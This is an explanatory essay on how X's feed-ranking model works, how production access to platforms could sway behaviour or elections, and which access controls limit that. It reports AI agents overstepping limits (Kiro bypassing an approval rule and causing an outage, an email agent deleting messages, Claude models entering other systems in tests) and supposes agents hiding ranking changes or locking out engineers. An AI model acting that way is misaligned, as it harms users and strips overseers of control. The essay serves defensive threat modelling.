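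After filtering, a second part of Phoenix predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post, from liking it to reporting it. A post's score is still a weighted sum of these predictions. The software then lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, so one person doesn't fill the feed.

Reactions such as blocking the author have negative weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a block −50. A user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 4% chance of replying and a 0.5% chance of blocking its author. The post scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.25 = 0.05. If someone with production access set the weight for blocks to zero, the score would rise sixfold to 0.30, and posts that annoy people would move up in everyone's feed.

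The January release left out these weights, the training data and the final model, according to *Code of X's Algorithm Published* by Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), other researchers said the code did little to explain how X works.

In August, X published its ranking weights and the rules that limit a post's visibility. Global Dating Insights' *X Opens More of Its Ranking Algorithm Code to The Public* puts the new codebase at roughly 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one. Under the new weights, copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it (Antipov, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, 2026).

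But X did not publish the trained parameters of its live Phoenix model, which are the numbers the model learned from users' past behavior and uses to make predictions. In May, X released a small trained version that lets outsiders run the main steps on their own computers, but its predictions may differ from those of the live model.

This gap matters because the trained model now makes most of the system's judgments. X reports that it has removed every hand-written rule for judging relevance from the model's inputs, so the model learns from what users did. Gregor Wiedemann of Leibniz-HBI argues that the model has learned to favor right-wing populist content because anger gets reactions, without anyone writing that preference into the code. His explanation is plausible, but reading the code can't confirm or refute it, because a model that favors one side can have the same code as one that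 doesn't and differ only in its parameters.

For the same reason, someone with production access could bias the feed by retraining the model, and a person reading the code would see nothing unusual. In July 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish all of the company's code and let outside reviewers check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The reviewers would also have to test the trained model to catch bias introduced by retraining.

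Reversing a change might not reverse its effects on people. In the 2023 experiment, users who switched off X's algorithm kept much the same opinions.

### A scoring model is not an agent

X ranks its feed with a model that takes in a user's history and some posts, and predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways. X built the model by adapting the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, from its published Grok-1 code. The Grok chatbot doesn't run the feed, though descriptions of it as "Grok-based" can give that impression. The ranking model can't send messages or use tools, and it doesn't make plans or try another approach if a post it ranked highly does badly.

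Such a model can still push many people in the same direction. Turning on X's older algorithm in 2023 made users' opinions on current events more conservative, even though its formula rewarded replies and likes rather than any election result. If X retrains the model on reactions to posts that the model itself selected, the feed could also drift toward provocative content without anyone intending it.

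An AI agent, by contrast, could try to bring about a particular result. With write access to the ranking system, it could change a weight, see how people responded, and change it again. The agent would then be using the scoring model as a tool, as X's engineers do. So whether an AI could steer a feed toward a goal depends more on which agents can edit the ranking system than on how advanced the scoring model is.

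### How much more reach does a platform have?

Facebook's 2010 experiment allows a rough comparison between ordinary accounts and production access. If an agent runs 1,000 accounts and each reaches 150 different people, about as many friends as the average user had in that experiment, it reaches 150,000 people with no overlap. If its message raises turnout by 0.39 percentage points, as Facebook's did, 585 more people vote (0.0039 × 150,000). If a platform shows the message to 100 million users with the same effect, 390,000 more people vote (0.0039 × 100,000,000), about 667 times as many.

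Better persuasion could not close this gap. Even if every person the accounts reached voted because of them, that would add only 150,000 votes. To get 390,000 extra votes at Facebook's rate, the agent would need about 667,000 accounts, which the platform would be much more likely to notice.

Even 585 is a generous estimate, because Facebook's message showed users photos of their friends, which accounts without real friends cannot do. Facebook also put its message at the top of the page on election day, whereas many followers of an ordinary account never see a given post.

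If the messages instead backfired as much as the emailed reminder in Florida did, contacting 150,000 people would reduce the number of votes by 795.

The estimate of 150 people per account could be far too low if a post goes viral. One post that 10 million people see would reach 67 times as many people as all the accounts in the example combined. But the operator can reach its users without a viral post, which ordinary users can't count on.

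### What would an agent add to a human insider?

A human employee with the same credentials could make any of these changes, but an agent would have some advantages in speed, tailoring messages and combining several platforms.

Speed matters more for trial and error than for a single change, since one engineer can already update a million servers within seconds. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm of AI agents could run millions of small tests and spread the most successful versions at machine speed. This would work better for clicks, which software can count immediately, than for votes, because clicks on Facebook's message were a poor guide to who had voted. An agent that kept the messages with the most clicks might choose ones that hardly affected turnout.

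An agent can also write a different message to each of a million people, which no employee has time to do. Personal information added little in the 2025 persuasion experiments, but those conversations were about policy. Tailoring might help more with practical requests, such as asking someone to get a flu shot at a clinic on their way home.

A personal agent may have access to its user's email, calendar, maps and social media together, while most employees have access to only one company's systems. The agent could email an invitation to get a flu shot, put an appointment in the calendar and send directions on the day. Each step would make the next one easier, so the combination might work better than any one message. There is very little evidence on this, and the six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X doesn't help much because it used the same kind of lever on all three.

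Human insiders also have strengths that an agent lacks. An experienced engineer knows much about how the company works that nobody has written down. Colleagues trust the engineer and may approve a change after a short conversation. An agent would have to learn more of this by trial and error, which leaves records in the company's logs. It also can't show up in person if someone wants to check who is asking.

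Agents still make mistakes that a competent employee would probably avoid, such as forgetting an instruction to wait for approval. These mistakes make a long, secret campaign less likely to succeed but accidents more likely. The threat of losing a job or going to prison deters many employees from misusing their access, but there is no reason to expect it to deter an AI agent in the same way. A company can revoke an agent's credentials much faster than it can investigate and dismiss an employee, but this works only if somebody notices the problem and the agent has no other way in.

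## Could misuse of platform access amount to a catastrophe?

Under bad conditions, misuse of a platform could harm a whole society, but there is no direct evidence that it could do permanent damage to humanity. Whether such misuse could amount to a catastrophe depends on the definition. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which would include extinction or a dictatorship that never ends. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses the much broader category of "societal-scale" harm, which covers damage to a whole society and sufficiently widespread harm to individuals. A long regional blackout or a stolen election would probably count as societal-scale harm, but people could recover from either.

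### The argument in four steps

The case that an AI agent could cause a catastrophe this way needs four things to happen:

1. The agent obtains write access to systems that reach a large part of the population.
2. It uses this access without anyone noticing, or faster than people can respond.
3. Enough people change their behavior to cause serious damage.
4. The damage lasts, or the agent disables the means of correcting it.

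Since all four steps have to happen, their probabilities multiply. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent gets the access, and each later step has a 30% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.3%. If each later step has an 80% chance instead, the total is about 5%. These numbers are invented, but success at the earlier steps may make the later ones more likely, because an agent skilled enough to take over a ranking system is probably also better than most at hiding what it does there.

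Some evidence suggests that agents can get access they shouldn't have. Claude models entered other organizations' systems during security tests, and Amazon's Kiro used an engineer's permissions to change a live service. But there seems to be no documented case of an agent gaining production access to a consumer platform and using it to steer the public. An agent may not need to break in if companies keep giving their agents more permissions.

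A platform can also change what people do without their knowledge. The 61 million people in Facebook's 2010 voting experiment did not know they were taking part, but Facebook's staff did, because they had helped set it up. An agent acting against a company's wishes would have to fool the employees as well as the users, and there is much less evidence that it could.

An agent that acts fast enough might not need secrecy. Critch and Russell give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when stock-trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Nobody could have stepped in that quickly. People reversed the damage afterward, but they could not reverse a death in a traffic jam or a blackout.

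Harm can also go unnoticed because it is slow. In a fictional story by Critch and Russell, a company with over a billion users adds a feature that drafts email replies and privately explains to the user why each reply is a good idea. The feature learns from which drafts people send. People send more of them when the explanation makes them nervous about offending someone, so the feature produces more such explanations. Everyone notices the pattern only years later, after many people have become excessively distrustful. No real email product is known to have had this effect. But the basic mechanism requires no break-in or hostile intent, and it is realistic, because X's ranking model also learns from what users do rather than from whether they are better off.

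A bigger problem for the argument is that experiments on real platforms found small average effects, usually a few percentage points or less. The best reply is that a small change can do great damage to a system already near its limit. In the simulation of fake electricity discounts, for example, large blackouts occurred mainly when the power lines had little spare capacity.

On most evenings, California's grid has far more power to spare than it did during the 2022 heat wave, so an agent that wanted to cause a blackout would have to wait for a similar emergency, when the grid's operators are watching most closely. It would then have to get people to use more electricity while officials were publicly asking them to use less.

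### Can people notice the harm and stop it?

The claim that the damage would last, or that nobody could correct it, is mostly conjecture. Operators have ended past incidents by removing the false information or turning a feature off. The taxi jam in Moscow lasted hours, and Google disabled its earthquake warnings in Brazil after one false alarm. To prevent such a fix, an agent would have to lock out the company's engineers or hide the change from them. Even then, the company could take the whole service offline, which would cause serious but temporary disruption if millions of people relied on it for directions or urgent messages.

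Some effects outlast the change that caused them. Users who switched off X's algorithm kept much the same opinions, and nobody can take back a vote after an election. But lasting effects can be small, and the opinion shifts on X were modest.

Other sources of information also limit the harm. Hawaii's emergency agency used social media to say that its missile alert was false well before it sent a correction to people's phones. To keep people believing something false for days, an agent would have to control most of the sources they might check, including television, rival apps and neighbors.

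Experiments on search engines suggest that warnings reduce the effect of biased results but don't eliminate it. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Search results that favored one candidate shifted undecided voters' preferences by 39.0%. According to an earlier summary by Epstein and Robertson (2016), a warning about the bias reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more forceful warning reduced it to 13.8%. On a real platform, though, someone would have to discover the bias before anyone could warn users about it.

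People are most likely to resist when they can see what a platform is doing. When TikTok asked its users for help against the bill, it gave its opponents in Congress another argument for passing it. A hidden change to a ranking formula would not provoke such a reaction until somebody revealed it.

### Could selective prompts decide an election?

Elections are the clearest case in which a small effect could have large consequences. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

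In *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, the law professor Zittrain (2014) imagines that Mark Zuckerberg wants a particular candidate to win. Facebook shows tens of millions of users a reminder to vote, like the one it tested in 2010, but leaves out users unsympathetic to his views. Many users state their politics, and Facebook can often predict other users' politics from the pages they like. Every reminder is truthful, and the company doesn't have to change anyone's mind. An AI agent with production access could presumably do the same.

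Suppose the platform reminds one million supporters of the favored candidate to vote. If turnout among them rises by 0.39 percentage points, as it did in 2010, the candidate gains 3,900 votes, about seven times Bush's margin. But the platform will misclassify some people. If 20% of the million actually support the opponent, the reminder produces 3,120 votes for the favored candidate and 780 for the other, a net gain of 2,340. The table shows the same calculation for the range of effects compatible with the 2010 data and for the smaller estimate from 2012.

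| Rise in turnout | Net votes gained if all one million are supporters | Net votes gained if 80% are supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 points (bottom of the 2010 range) | 600 | 360 |
| 0.24 points (2012 estimate) | 2,400 | 1,440 |
| 0.39 points (2010 estimate) | 3,900 | 2,340 |
| 0.72 points (top of the 2010 range) | 7,200 | 4,320 |

Targeting would not have to be very accurate. With a rise of 0.39 points, the net gain would exceed 537 votes if at least 57% of the reminder's recipients supported the favored candidate. The gain could also be larger than the table shows, because in both of Facebook's experiments the message seemed to get some of the recipients' close friends to vote.

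The main limit is that very few elections are this close. Bush's margin was less than 0.01% of the votes cast in Florida. Had the margin been one percentage point, or about 60,000 votes, the platform would have had to remind more than 15 million supporters, over twice the number of people who voted in the state. The platform also couldn't know in advance which state would be decided by a few hundred votes. It could send the reminder everywhere, but then more people might notice.

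Facebook's experiments didn't test a partisan reminder, either, and supporters of one party might respond differently from the average user. Some reminders reduce turnout, as the email to Florida voters did in 2016.

In The New Republic, Zittrain calls the threat of users leaving in anger the most important safeguard. But he thinks it is weak in this case, because a personalized feed has no standard version to compare it with. The people who never got the reminder have the best reason to complain, and they may never learn that it existed. This may understate the risk of exposure. Millions of people would see the reminder, some would mention it to friends who had not, and an employee might tell a reporter, although the secret would only have to last until the polls closed.

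A platform could therefore plausibly decide an extremely close election. That would be a grave abuse, but voters normally get another chance a few years later. It would become an existential catastrophe only if other events followed, for example if the winner abolished fair elections and nobody could ever restore them.

### Platforms as part of a larger danger

Researchers who study extreme risks from AI mostly treat platforms as one of several contributing causes. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) comes closest to describing what could follow a stolen election. In one of its scenarios, a head of state gains sole access to a huge AI workforce that is superhuman at persuasion and political strategy. Targeted influence campaigns help the ruling party win by a landslide, and the head of state then removes the remaining checks on the office.

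In another scenario, military plotters hack an AI system that advises most of the armed forces and have it tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. Coups often succeed because potential opponents think resistance is hopeless, so a small force can be enough. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. A false announcement on consumer platforms might discourage the public in the same way, but this scenario concerns the military's own systems. The plotters would also need people or machines to seize key buildings.

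Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that AI would have to become far more capable before it notably increased the risk of a coup, and they are most worried about military AI. Their assumptions about persuasion have since become more realistic, because AI has beaten professional canvassers and elite debaters in text conversations, though that is still far from winning an election by a landslide.

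Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that search engines and social media feeds can be existential risk factors, even if no one seizes power. An existential risk factor may not cause a catastrophe by itself, but it makes one more likely or makes people less able to respond. War between major powers is a standard example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. In their account, companies use AI to make search engines and feeds as profitable as possible, which favors emotional content and increases misinformation and polarization. Politicians then find it harder to compromise, and the public finds it harder to agree on how to respond to a pandemic or climate change.

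The argument about pandemics is the most concrete, because the outcome depends on whether millions of people trust official advice enough to stay home or get vaccinated. The Danish trials support part of this argument, since official letters got many more younger people with chronic diseases to have a flu shot. A provider that hid such messages could presumably keep many people from getting a vaccine. The argument about polarization has weakened since 2022, because experiments that changed people's feeds for months found little or no effect on polarization. Those studies can't rule out a larger effect on society over many years, but they provide little support for one.

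Even a small factor could matter if it affects several risks at once. If worse public decisions raised one risk from 1% to 1.1%, that increase would be small, but they might raise other risks too. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen map such connections without estimating how strong they are. They acknowledge that AI could also help people respond to these dangers, but they leave this out of their analysis.

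*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a still slower process in which people lose influence over society without any AI system planning it. According to the paper, recommendation algorithms and A/B testing, which compares different versions of a product on its users, have already made online content more addictive. More capable AI could find people's psychological weaknesses faster. Society took decades to learn about the dangers of spam, online radicalization and social media addiction, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will create new dangers faster than people can learn to recognize them. Meanwhile, people would get more of their news and entertainment from AI systems that select or create it.

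An operator's ability to switch a system off is less reassuring here, because the system would be making money and doing what the company wanted. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the public would stop the process even if it noticed. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A government could restrict what AI systems show people, but it would then gain more power over what its citizens see and believe. These mechanisms are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much influence people have already lost. It suggests tracking, among other things, the shares of widely consumed content created by humans and by AI, which would help show whether the process is under way.

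*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how several AI-related harms could lead to catastrophe by making one another worse. Disinformation could leave people unable to agree on which problems are real, so a cyberattack or a biological weapon would do more damage. Bales notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. Harms can also partly cancel out, for instance if a dramatic AI accident leads to careful regulation that prevents other harms. Bales leaves most such possibilities aside to explore how badly things could go. The paper argues that this kind of catastrophe deserves study, but does not estimate how likely it is.

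*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) illustrates a similar idea with a story set in 2040. AI assistants and recommender systems constantly adjust how they manipulate people, while mass unemployment, surveillance and cyberattacks also weaken society. Eventually an event that a healthier society could have survived causes a collapse. This thought experiment shows how such a catastrophe could unfold without a sudden AI takeover, but it isn't evidence that the separate harms would combine in this way.

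### Would several levers add up?

Levers may interact, as harms do in Bales's argument. Suppose an agent uses a notification, an email and a change to a feed, each of which alone would change what 1% of people do. If all three sway the same people, the total is still 1%. If they work independently, it is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The total could be higher if each message makes the next more believable, or lower if so many messages make people suspicious. No study has measured which of these happens when someone uses several levers on real platforms.

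The closest study is a laboratory experiment by Epstein, Newland and Peeler (2024), *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*. They showed 536 people similarly biased content about political candidates on imitations of Google, Alexa and X, one after another, and asked about their voting preferences before the first platform and after each one. The number of people choosing the candidate the content favored was 42.4% above its starting level after one platform, 56.5% after two and 66.7% after three.

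These are relative increases, as the formula on a poster by Epstein (2024) shows. If 100 people chose the candidate at the start, about 142 did so after the first platform, 157 after the second and 167 after the third. The researchers call the effects additive, but the first platform added about 42 people, the second 14 and the third only 10. The gains probably shrank because the people who were easiest to persuade had already changed their minds. The platforms came in random order, so the decline isn't due to the weakest one coming last.

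The experiment shows that a second and a third platform can add to the effect, at least in a single sitting, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in real life. The participants were undecided voters who had just been given one-sided information, whereas voters in a real election hear from friends, news organizations and the other campaign. No actual votes were at stake, and the participants answered the same questions four times, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

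A company with several large platforms could run a much better test without harming anyone. Google, for example, could randomly assign volunteers to get a flu-shot reminder by email, by phone notification, by both or not at all, and then check who got vaccinated. If each reminder alone raised vaccination by one percentage point and both together raised it by three, the levers would be reinforcing each other. If both together raised it by only one point, the second reminder would add nothing.

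That test would not cover what may be the most dangerous combination, in which one lever causes the harm and another delays the correction. People in Hawaii would have believed the false alert for longer if they had also been unable to see the denial on social media. But an agent would usually need access to several companies' systems at once, and each company has its own staff and security. If it had an independent 10% chance of getting into each of three companies, its chance of getting into all three would be one in a thousand. The chance would be much higher if the companies shared a supplier with access to all their systems, or if they all used the same faulty agent.

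## Which access controls matter most?

Least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs, probably matters most. When a company ignores it, the other controls become easy to get around.

A reasonable first guess is that three other controls matter most, because they limit anyone, human or AI. Two-person approval blocks a sensitive action until a second authorized person agrees. A staged rollout releases a change to a small share of users first and widens it only if nothing goes wrong. A cap limits how much one account or employee can do in a given time. Companies can also keep logs that an agent can't alter, and require an agent to get its user's confirmation before taking an important action.

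An access control matters more if it would have stopped a real incident, if it greatly reduces the number of people a misuse can reach, and if it adds little delay or cost. Twitter, now X, is the best company to test these criteria on, because a criminal trial, a state investigation and a whistleblower all revealed how it handled access.

### Twitter's access failures

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa from 2013 to 2015. Prosecutors said he gave a Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents for a $42,000 watch and two payments of $100,000 (Star-Telegram, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*, 2026). Between December 2014 and February 2015, he repeatedly looked up a critic of the Saudi royal family in an internal tool called Profile Viewer, according to the legal blog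 The Volokh Conspiracy (2024). The tool let him search for users by name and see their email addresses and phone numbers.

A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of fraud, acting as a foreign agent and other crimes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction on one count, falsifying a document, because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, but it left the foreign-agent and fraud convictions in place. A second employee, Ali Alzabarah, left the United States before prosecutors charged him. Senator Chuck Grassley later said the two men had been able to give Saudi Arabia personal information on more than 6,000 people, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2022) of a Senate hearing.

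Cooley (2020) writes in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* that the takeover of prominent Twitter accounts in July 2020 began with phone calls from people pretending to work in the company's IT department. Four employees gave the callers their login details. The Department of Financial Services investigated because the attackers hijacked the accounts of several cryptocurrency companies it regulates. It found that Twitter had no chief information security officer at the time and that its access controls were inadequate.

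The first employee to fall for the calls had no access to the tools for managing accounts. According to SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack*, the attackers used that person's login to find out which employees had access, and went after them the next day. Some employees reported the calls to an internal fraud team, but the attackers controlled the accounts they wanted about 24 hours after the first call. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) reports that the attackers targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45 and opened the private messages of 36. The hijacked accounts included those of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Bill Gates.

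The attackers used them to post a bitcoin scam, which earned about $118,000. This was a modest sum for messages that reached millions of people, and cryptocurrency exchanges limited it by quickly blocking transfers to the scammers. An attacker spreading a false emergency warning would not have needed anyone to send money.

Two former employees told Menn, Paul and Satter (2020), in *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid Hack*, that more than 1,000 employees and contractors could have handed over accounts in the same way. The New York investigators also put the number of employees with access above 1,000. But after an employee briefly deleted Donald Trump's account in 2017, Twitter let far fewer people change the accounts of national leaders. Menn and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the attackers took over Biden's account but not Trump's. This compares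 only two accounts, and the attackers may never have tried to take Trump's, but it is the closest thing to a test of least privilege in the evidence from the incident.

Twitter cut access to its tools after the attack and warned that it would be slower to help users and deal with reported tweets. It also began requiring security keys, which attackers can't easily trick people into giving away, and said that employees had to give specific reasons for looking at customer data.

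Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker whom Twitter hired that November to run its security, described a much bigger problem. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, he tried to restrict production access because he worried that an employee who sympathized with the rioters might manipulate the platform. He learned that every engineer had this access and that nobody logged who used it or what they did, according to his disclosure to US authorities, quoted in CNN's *How Twitter's security affects your security* (2022). In *Questions for the Record* (2022), his written answers to senators, Zatko adds that numerous engineers told him anyone with basic production access could work out how to tweet as any user. Engineers also tested changes directly on the live service because Twitter had no separate test environment.

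If Zatko is right, the 2020 attackers used one of the less powerful systems. The support tools let them take over accounts one at a time, but production access could have let them change what every user saw.

Twitter fired Zatko in January 2022 for what it said was poor performance, and it called his disclosure a false narrative full of inaccuracies. The company said engineers and product staff could enter the production environment only if they had a specific business reason. Its account and Zatko's could both be accurate if Twitter had such a rule but didn't enforce it in software. Zatko had a motive to make the company look bad, but he had also run the department responsible and testified under oath. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, admitted in 2020 that the company had fallen behind on restricting its internal tools.

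A similar but weaker allegation concerns WhatsApp. Attaullah Baig, a former WhatsApp security official, sued its owner, Meta, in 2025. According to CyberScoop, he claims an internal test found that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data. They could allegedly copy it without leaving an audit trail, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*. WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, so the claim concerns other user data. Meta replied that it had fired Baig for poor performance and that he was distorting its security work.

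A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, mainly because Baig had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of securities rules (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026)). She dismissed it without prejudice, so he could refile, and her reasons don't settle whether the engineers had the access he described. Even if they did, his allegation about copying data doesn't show that 1,500 people could change what WhatsApp's users see.

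### Which incidents would each control have stopped?

The table applies the controls to eight incidents, including one in which Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, had engineers boost his own posts. "Stop" means the control would probably have prevented the harm, "limit" means it would have made the harm smaller or shorter, and a dash means it would have made little difference. These entries are judgments, and some depend on details the companies never published.

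| Incident | Least privilege | Caps | Two-person approval | Staged rollout | User confirmation | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi lookups at Twitter, 2014–15 | Limit | Limit | – | – | – | Limit |
| Hawaii's false missile alert, 2018 | – | – | Stop | – | – | – |
| Takeover of Twitter accounts, 2020 | Limit | Limit | Limit | – | – | Limit |
| Taxi jam in Moscow, 2022 | – | Stop | – | – | – | – |
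| Musk's boost on Twitter, 2023 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Google's faulty policy change, 2025 | – | – | – | Limit | – | – |
| Outage caused by Amazon's Kiro, 2025 | Stop | – | Bypassed | – | – | – |
| Deletion of Yue's emails, 2026 | Stop | Limit | – | – | Stop | – |

Least privilege and caps would each have helped in four of the eight cases. The table understates how much staged rollouts help, because the public rarely hears about a bad change that a company catches at 1% of users.

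The next table ranks the controls, taking into account their reach and cost as well.

| Control, most important first | Reach it removes | Delay or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | All of it for people and agents who lose access, none for those who keep it | Slower support, and time spent managing permissions |
| Caps | Everything above the cap | Blocks some legitimate heavy use |
| Two-person approval | All of it, if the second person refuses | Minutes to hours per action |
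| Staged rollout | 99% while a change is at 1% of users | Hours or days per change |
| User confirmation | All of it for the action refused, usually in one user's account | A few seconds per action, and the user's attention |
| Logs | None directly | Storage, and people to read them |

Caps, approval and staged rollouts each suit a different lever, so their order is close to arbitrary. For a notification to every user, for example, approval is more useful than a cap on the number of messages, because one message is enough to do the damage.

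### How the controls work

A company applies least privilege by listing the access each job requires and having its software refuse everything else. The benefit grows as fewer people have access. Suppose an employee who gets a fraudulent call has a 2% chance of giving up a working login. If attackers can call 100 people who have access to the account tools, the chance that at least one gives up a login is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only ten people have access, it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Attackers could call the same ten people again, but the company can train ten people much better than a large group.

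Short-lived credentials reduce the risk further. If a login to the account tools expires after an hour, attackers who steal one have to steal another to keep their access. Agents also need identities of their own. If Kiro had not inherited an engineer's permissions, it would have had only those it needed to fix its bug, and Amazon could have shut its account without locking out the engineer.

Giving each agent an identity is harder when a user brings an agent from another company. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a federal appeals court refused to block the agent for now. The judges concluded that, on the facts so far, it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers, with help from Perplexity's tool. If that view prevails, platforms can't rely on the main US anti-hacking law to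 keep out an agent that a user has invited. They would need technical limits, such as separate permissions for reading and buying.

Least privilege doesn't prevent harm by someone whose job requires the dangerous permission. Hawaii's emergency officer was supposed to be able to send alerts. Abouammo's case is less clear. As a partnerships manager, he might sometimes have needed to contact a prominent user, but it is hard to see why he needed a government critic's phone number.

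A cap limits how many accounts each worker can change or look up in a given period. For example, the software might let each support worker change the login details of five accounts an hour. If the 2020 attackers had controlled two such workers for two hours, they could have taken 20 accounts instead of 45. They would presumably have picked the most valuable ones, though, so the cap would have reduced the harm by less than half. Caps work better against bulk data theft. At 20 lookups a day, collecting data on 6,000 people would take 300 days. A cap wouldn't prevent someone from finding one dissident's phone number, because that takes only a single lookup.

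Caps are especially useful against AI agents because they remove the advantage of speed. An agent that could delete 10,000 emails in a minute does no more damage than a slow human if the limit is 20 an hour. Caps also apply to outsiders with ordinary accounts, as WhatsApp's forwarding limits do. In Moscow, a limit on simultaneous bookings to one address would have prevented most of the jam, although Yandex would have needed an exception for concerts and airports.

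With two-person approval, the software holds an action until someone with a different login approves it. In Hawaii, colleagues who heard the same recording realized it was a drill, so a second person would probably have refused to approve the alert. After the Twitter takeover, Edward Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, recommended this control for the most sensitive account changes. John Adams, a former Twitter security engineer, proposed it for every account with more than 10,000 followers.

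Requiring a second person's approval might not have stopped the attackers in 2020. Four employees gave up their logins, and if at least two of them could use the account tools, the attackers could have approved their own requests. The value of a second approval depends on how independent it is of the first. A company therefore gains little by having two copies of one AI agent approve each other's work, because both may make the same mistake.

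In a staged rollout, software applies a change to perhaps 1% of users, compares them with everyone else, and reverses the change if something gets worse. On a service with 200 million users, a faulty setting would reach two million people before the fault was detected, instead of all 200 million. If Google had released its faulty policy change in one region first, the outage would have stayed there.

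Some faults don't appear in small trials. Summer Yue's email agent worked on a test inbox but failed on her larger main one. Similarly, if a map app sends 1% of drivers down a country road, traffic may flow easily and the automatic check finds nothing wrong, but traffic stops when the app then sends everyone.

The automatic halt also needs to measure what people do, not just whether the servers are healthy. The software could check traffic counts on small streets for a routing change and what users see for a ranking change.

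User confirmation also has to be built into the software, rather than given as an instruction that the agent can lose. If Gmail had held each batch of deletions until Yue pressed a button, her emails would have been safe even if the agent forgot her instructions. The button should also describe exactly what will happen, unlike the prompt in Hawaii, which was the same for tests and real alerts.

Logs are the only control in the list that prevents nothing by itself. To keep an agent from hiding what it did, a company sends a record of every action to a separate system where the agent can't edit or delete it. Twitter's records of Abouammo's lookups later showed what he had done. But as Menn and colleagues point out, logs can prevent a breach only if alarms or constant reviews draw attention to them. An alarm for repeated views of a dissident's contact details might have ended the lookups within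 days. Logs are still worth having because without them a company can't tell what an intruder changed or whether all the changes have been reversed.

Approval, staged rollouts and caps restrict both people and agents, and they can remove most of the reach of a bad change. But they are software settings, so someone with enough access can switch them off or go around them. Kiro got past an approval rule this way. If every Twitter engineer could alter the live service without leaving a record, as Zatko says, a cap would have restricted only those who chose to respect it. This is the main reason to put least privilege first.

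### Routine approvals and emergencies

Approvals become less reliable as they become more frequent. At peak times, Meta's staff and software make several sets of settings changes every second. If people had to approve just one change a second and spent 30 seconds on each, Meta would need 30 reviewers working without a break, and 30 seconds is hardly enough to understand a complicated change. Reviewers who approve hundreds of harmless requests in a row also stop expecting a harmful one. Likewise, a user who has to confirm every email an agent archives will soon click without reading.

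Platforms should require approval for very few actions. Good candidates are messages to all users, settings that apply worldwide and changes to the most followed accounts. Caps and staged rollouts can cover the rest because they don't depend on anyone's attention.

In an emergency, delay can do more harm than misuse. California's alert went out three minutes after the governor authorized it. That is enough time for a second person to check the wording, but not for a staged rollout over several hours. An earthquake warning may have to go out within seconds, so the checks have to happen before the system is switched on.

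Stopping an action should also be easier than starting it. If Hawaii had required two people to send an alert but only one to withdraw it, both the false alarm and the slow correction would have been less likely. An attacker with one person's access could then cancel a real warning, but the state's emergency agency could limit that danger by having the system immediately notify other officials of any withdrawal.

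Many companies give a few engineers an emergency override for outages, called "break-glass" access. It works at once, alerts colleagues, records what the engineer does and expires after a short time. Without it, people tend to keep broad permanent access in case they need it, which defeats least privilege.

Emergency measures can disrupt users who weren't attacked. To contain the 2020 attack, Twitter stopped many accounts from tweeting or changing their passwords, including accounts the attackers had never touched. It restored tweeting for many of them later the same day. The measure was probably justified, since Twitter didn't yet know how many accounts the attackers could take over.

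### When the owner gives the order

In February 2023, four months after buying Twitter, Musk posted a tweet about the Super Bowl that got about 9 million views, while President Biden's tweet about the game got nearly 29 million. Musk flew back to the company's offices that night, and roughly 80 people worked on the problem, according to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* (2023). By the next afternoon, the ranking software was multiplying the scores of his tweets by 1,000 and exempting him from the rules that kept any one account from flooding the feed. By one internal estimate, more than 90% of his followers were then seeing his tweets.

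Musk called the story "bogus" (Fortune, 2023). But Platformer had documents as well as interviews, and tweet data collected by researchers at Queensland University of Technology appear to support its report (Nickels, 2023, *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach of Elon Musk's tweets*). After users complained, Twitter reduced the multiplier but did not remove it.

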